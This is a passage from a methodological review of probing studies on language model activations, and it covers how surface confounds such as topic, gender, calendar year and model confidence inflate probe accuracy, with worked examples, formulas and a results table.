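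A better design would use several datasets for each type and test on datasets not used in training, or put all the types in one dataset. Choo and colleagues did something similar by writing one request from each class for every scenario, so that the topic of a request didn't reveal its class.

Correcting for surface differences afterwards is difficult even when the correction doesn't remove the signal. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a benchmark had been in a model's training data, by comparing its items with items the model shouldn't have seen. If the unseen items are more recent, they differ in topic and style, and a classifier with no access to the model can separate the two sets. Braun therefore requires two sets that nobody could tell apart from the text alone. The method also subtracts an estimate of any remaining surface difference, but that estimate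 was so noisy that including its uncertainty raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Editing the nuisance

If researchers can name the nuisance, they can change it in the input and measure how the probe's score responds. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, starts with a simple calculation. Let the label $T$ and the nuisance $N$ each be 0 or 1, and compare the scores

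$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Examples with $T = 1$ have an $s_2$ of at least 1, and those with $T = 0$ at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one and have an AUC of 1, but only $s_2$ changes when an edit changes $N$. Klein measures this as

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in score when an edit flips only } N}{\text{average score gap between the two values of } T},$$

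which is 0 for $s_1$ and $\alpha$ for $s_2$. At a value of 1, changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the label.

The study used four pairs of label and nuisance, two language models and 70 linear probes per pair, differing in layer and training method. In the training data, the nuisance matched the label in 90 per cent of cases. To change gender in a biography, for example, a language model swapped the pronouns, first name and gendered nouns. Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. The table covers the probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best one's.

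| Label and nuisance | Best AUC, Qwen2.5-7B | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Qwen2.5-7B | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service; opinion of its food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review; words such as "not" | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review; first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

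Equally accurate probes could therefore differ several-fold in how much they responded to the nuisance. For some of the service probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the score most of the way from one class to the other. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had a median effect of only 0.01 to 0.06.

The probes relied on the nuisance mainly because of their training data. People use the first person about equally often in positive and negative reviews, but when Klein selected training reviews in which the first person was associated with negative sentiment, the probes responded to it. When Klein trained the probes on data in which nuisance and label were unrelated, the net effect mostly disappeared, except in some of the restaurant probes.

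Klein also chose probes by their AUC on examples where the label and nuisance disagreed. The candidates included probes trained after removing the average difference that the nuisance makes within each class. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered $\mathrm{CF}_N$ from 0.22 to 0.03 for gender and from 0.69 to 0.34 for food, and AUC fell by no more than 0.007 on average. The removal preserves the label here because the training data, unlike that of the reasoning study, contained some exceptions, such as female surgeons and male nurses, so Klein could estimate the effects of gender and occupation separately.

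Edits test only the nuisance the researcher thought of, and they can change other things too. Two language models reviewed a sample of the accepted negation edits and flagged 12 to 22 per cent as having changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. Such unintended changes matter most for small effects, such as those in the negation row.

### Confidence and calendar years

A confound can also come from the network's own output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to detect where a language model predicts the next token badly, as measured by the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token). In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence (its highest next-token probability)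 and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed an average of 60.3 per cent of the correlation.

Confidence is closely related to the target here, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence whenever its top prediction is right. The control therefore measures how much the probe adds to confidence, which anyone can read from the output. A shuffled-label control can't measure this, because shuffling also removes the labels' relation to confidence.

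Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found a signal that held up better. They trained probes to detect when a model's knowledge is out of date, using 3,511 questions such as who coached a certain team in a certain year. A fact can only be out of date if it changed after the model's training data ended, so most of the outdated cases were questions about recent years, and a probe could do well just by detecting a recent year in the question. On all the questions, the probes' AUC was 0.94 to 0.97 across six models. When they trained and tested only on questions about years after each model's training data ended, with different facts in the training and test sets, the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. The best layer also changed in five of the six models, in one case from layer 10 to layer 33, so the confound had affected where the information seemed to be as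 well as how strong it was.

The model's confidence doesn't explain the result, because methods based on its uncertainty had average AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.57. Pairs of models also received identical questions about facts that had changed after one model's training data ended but before the other's did. The probe on the older model gave the higher score in 97.5 to 99.8 per cent of comparisons.

They argue that this rules out every explanation based on the input. It does rule out a single rule that depends only on the question, but each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depend on when that model's data ended. Two probes that had learned different thresholds for the year would also disagree about identical questions. Training a word-count classifier on each model's labels and testing the classifiers on the same questions would show how much of the disagreement the year alone can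 produce.
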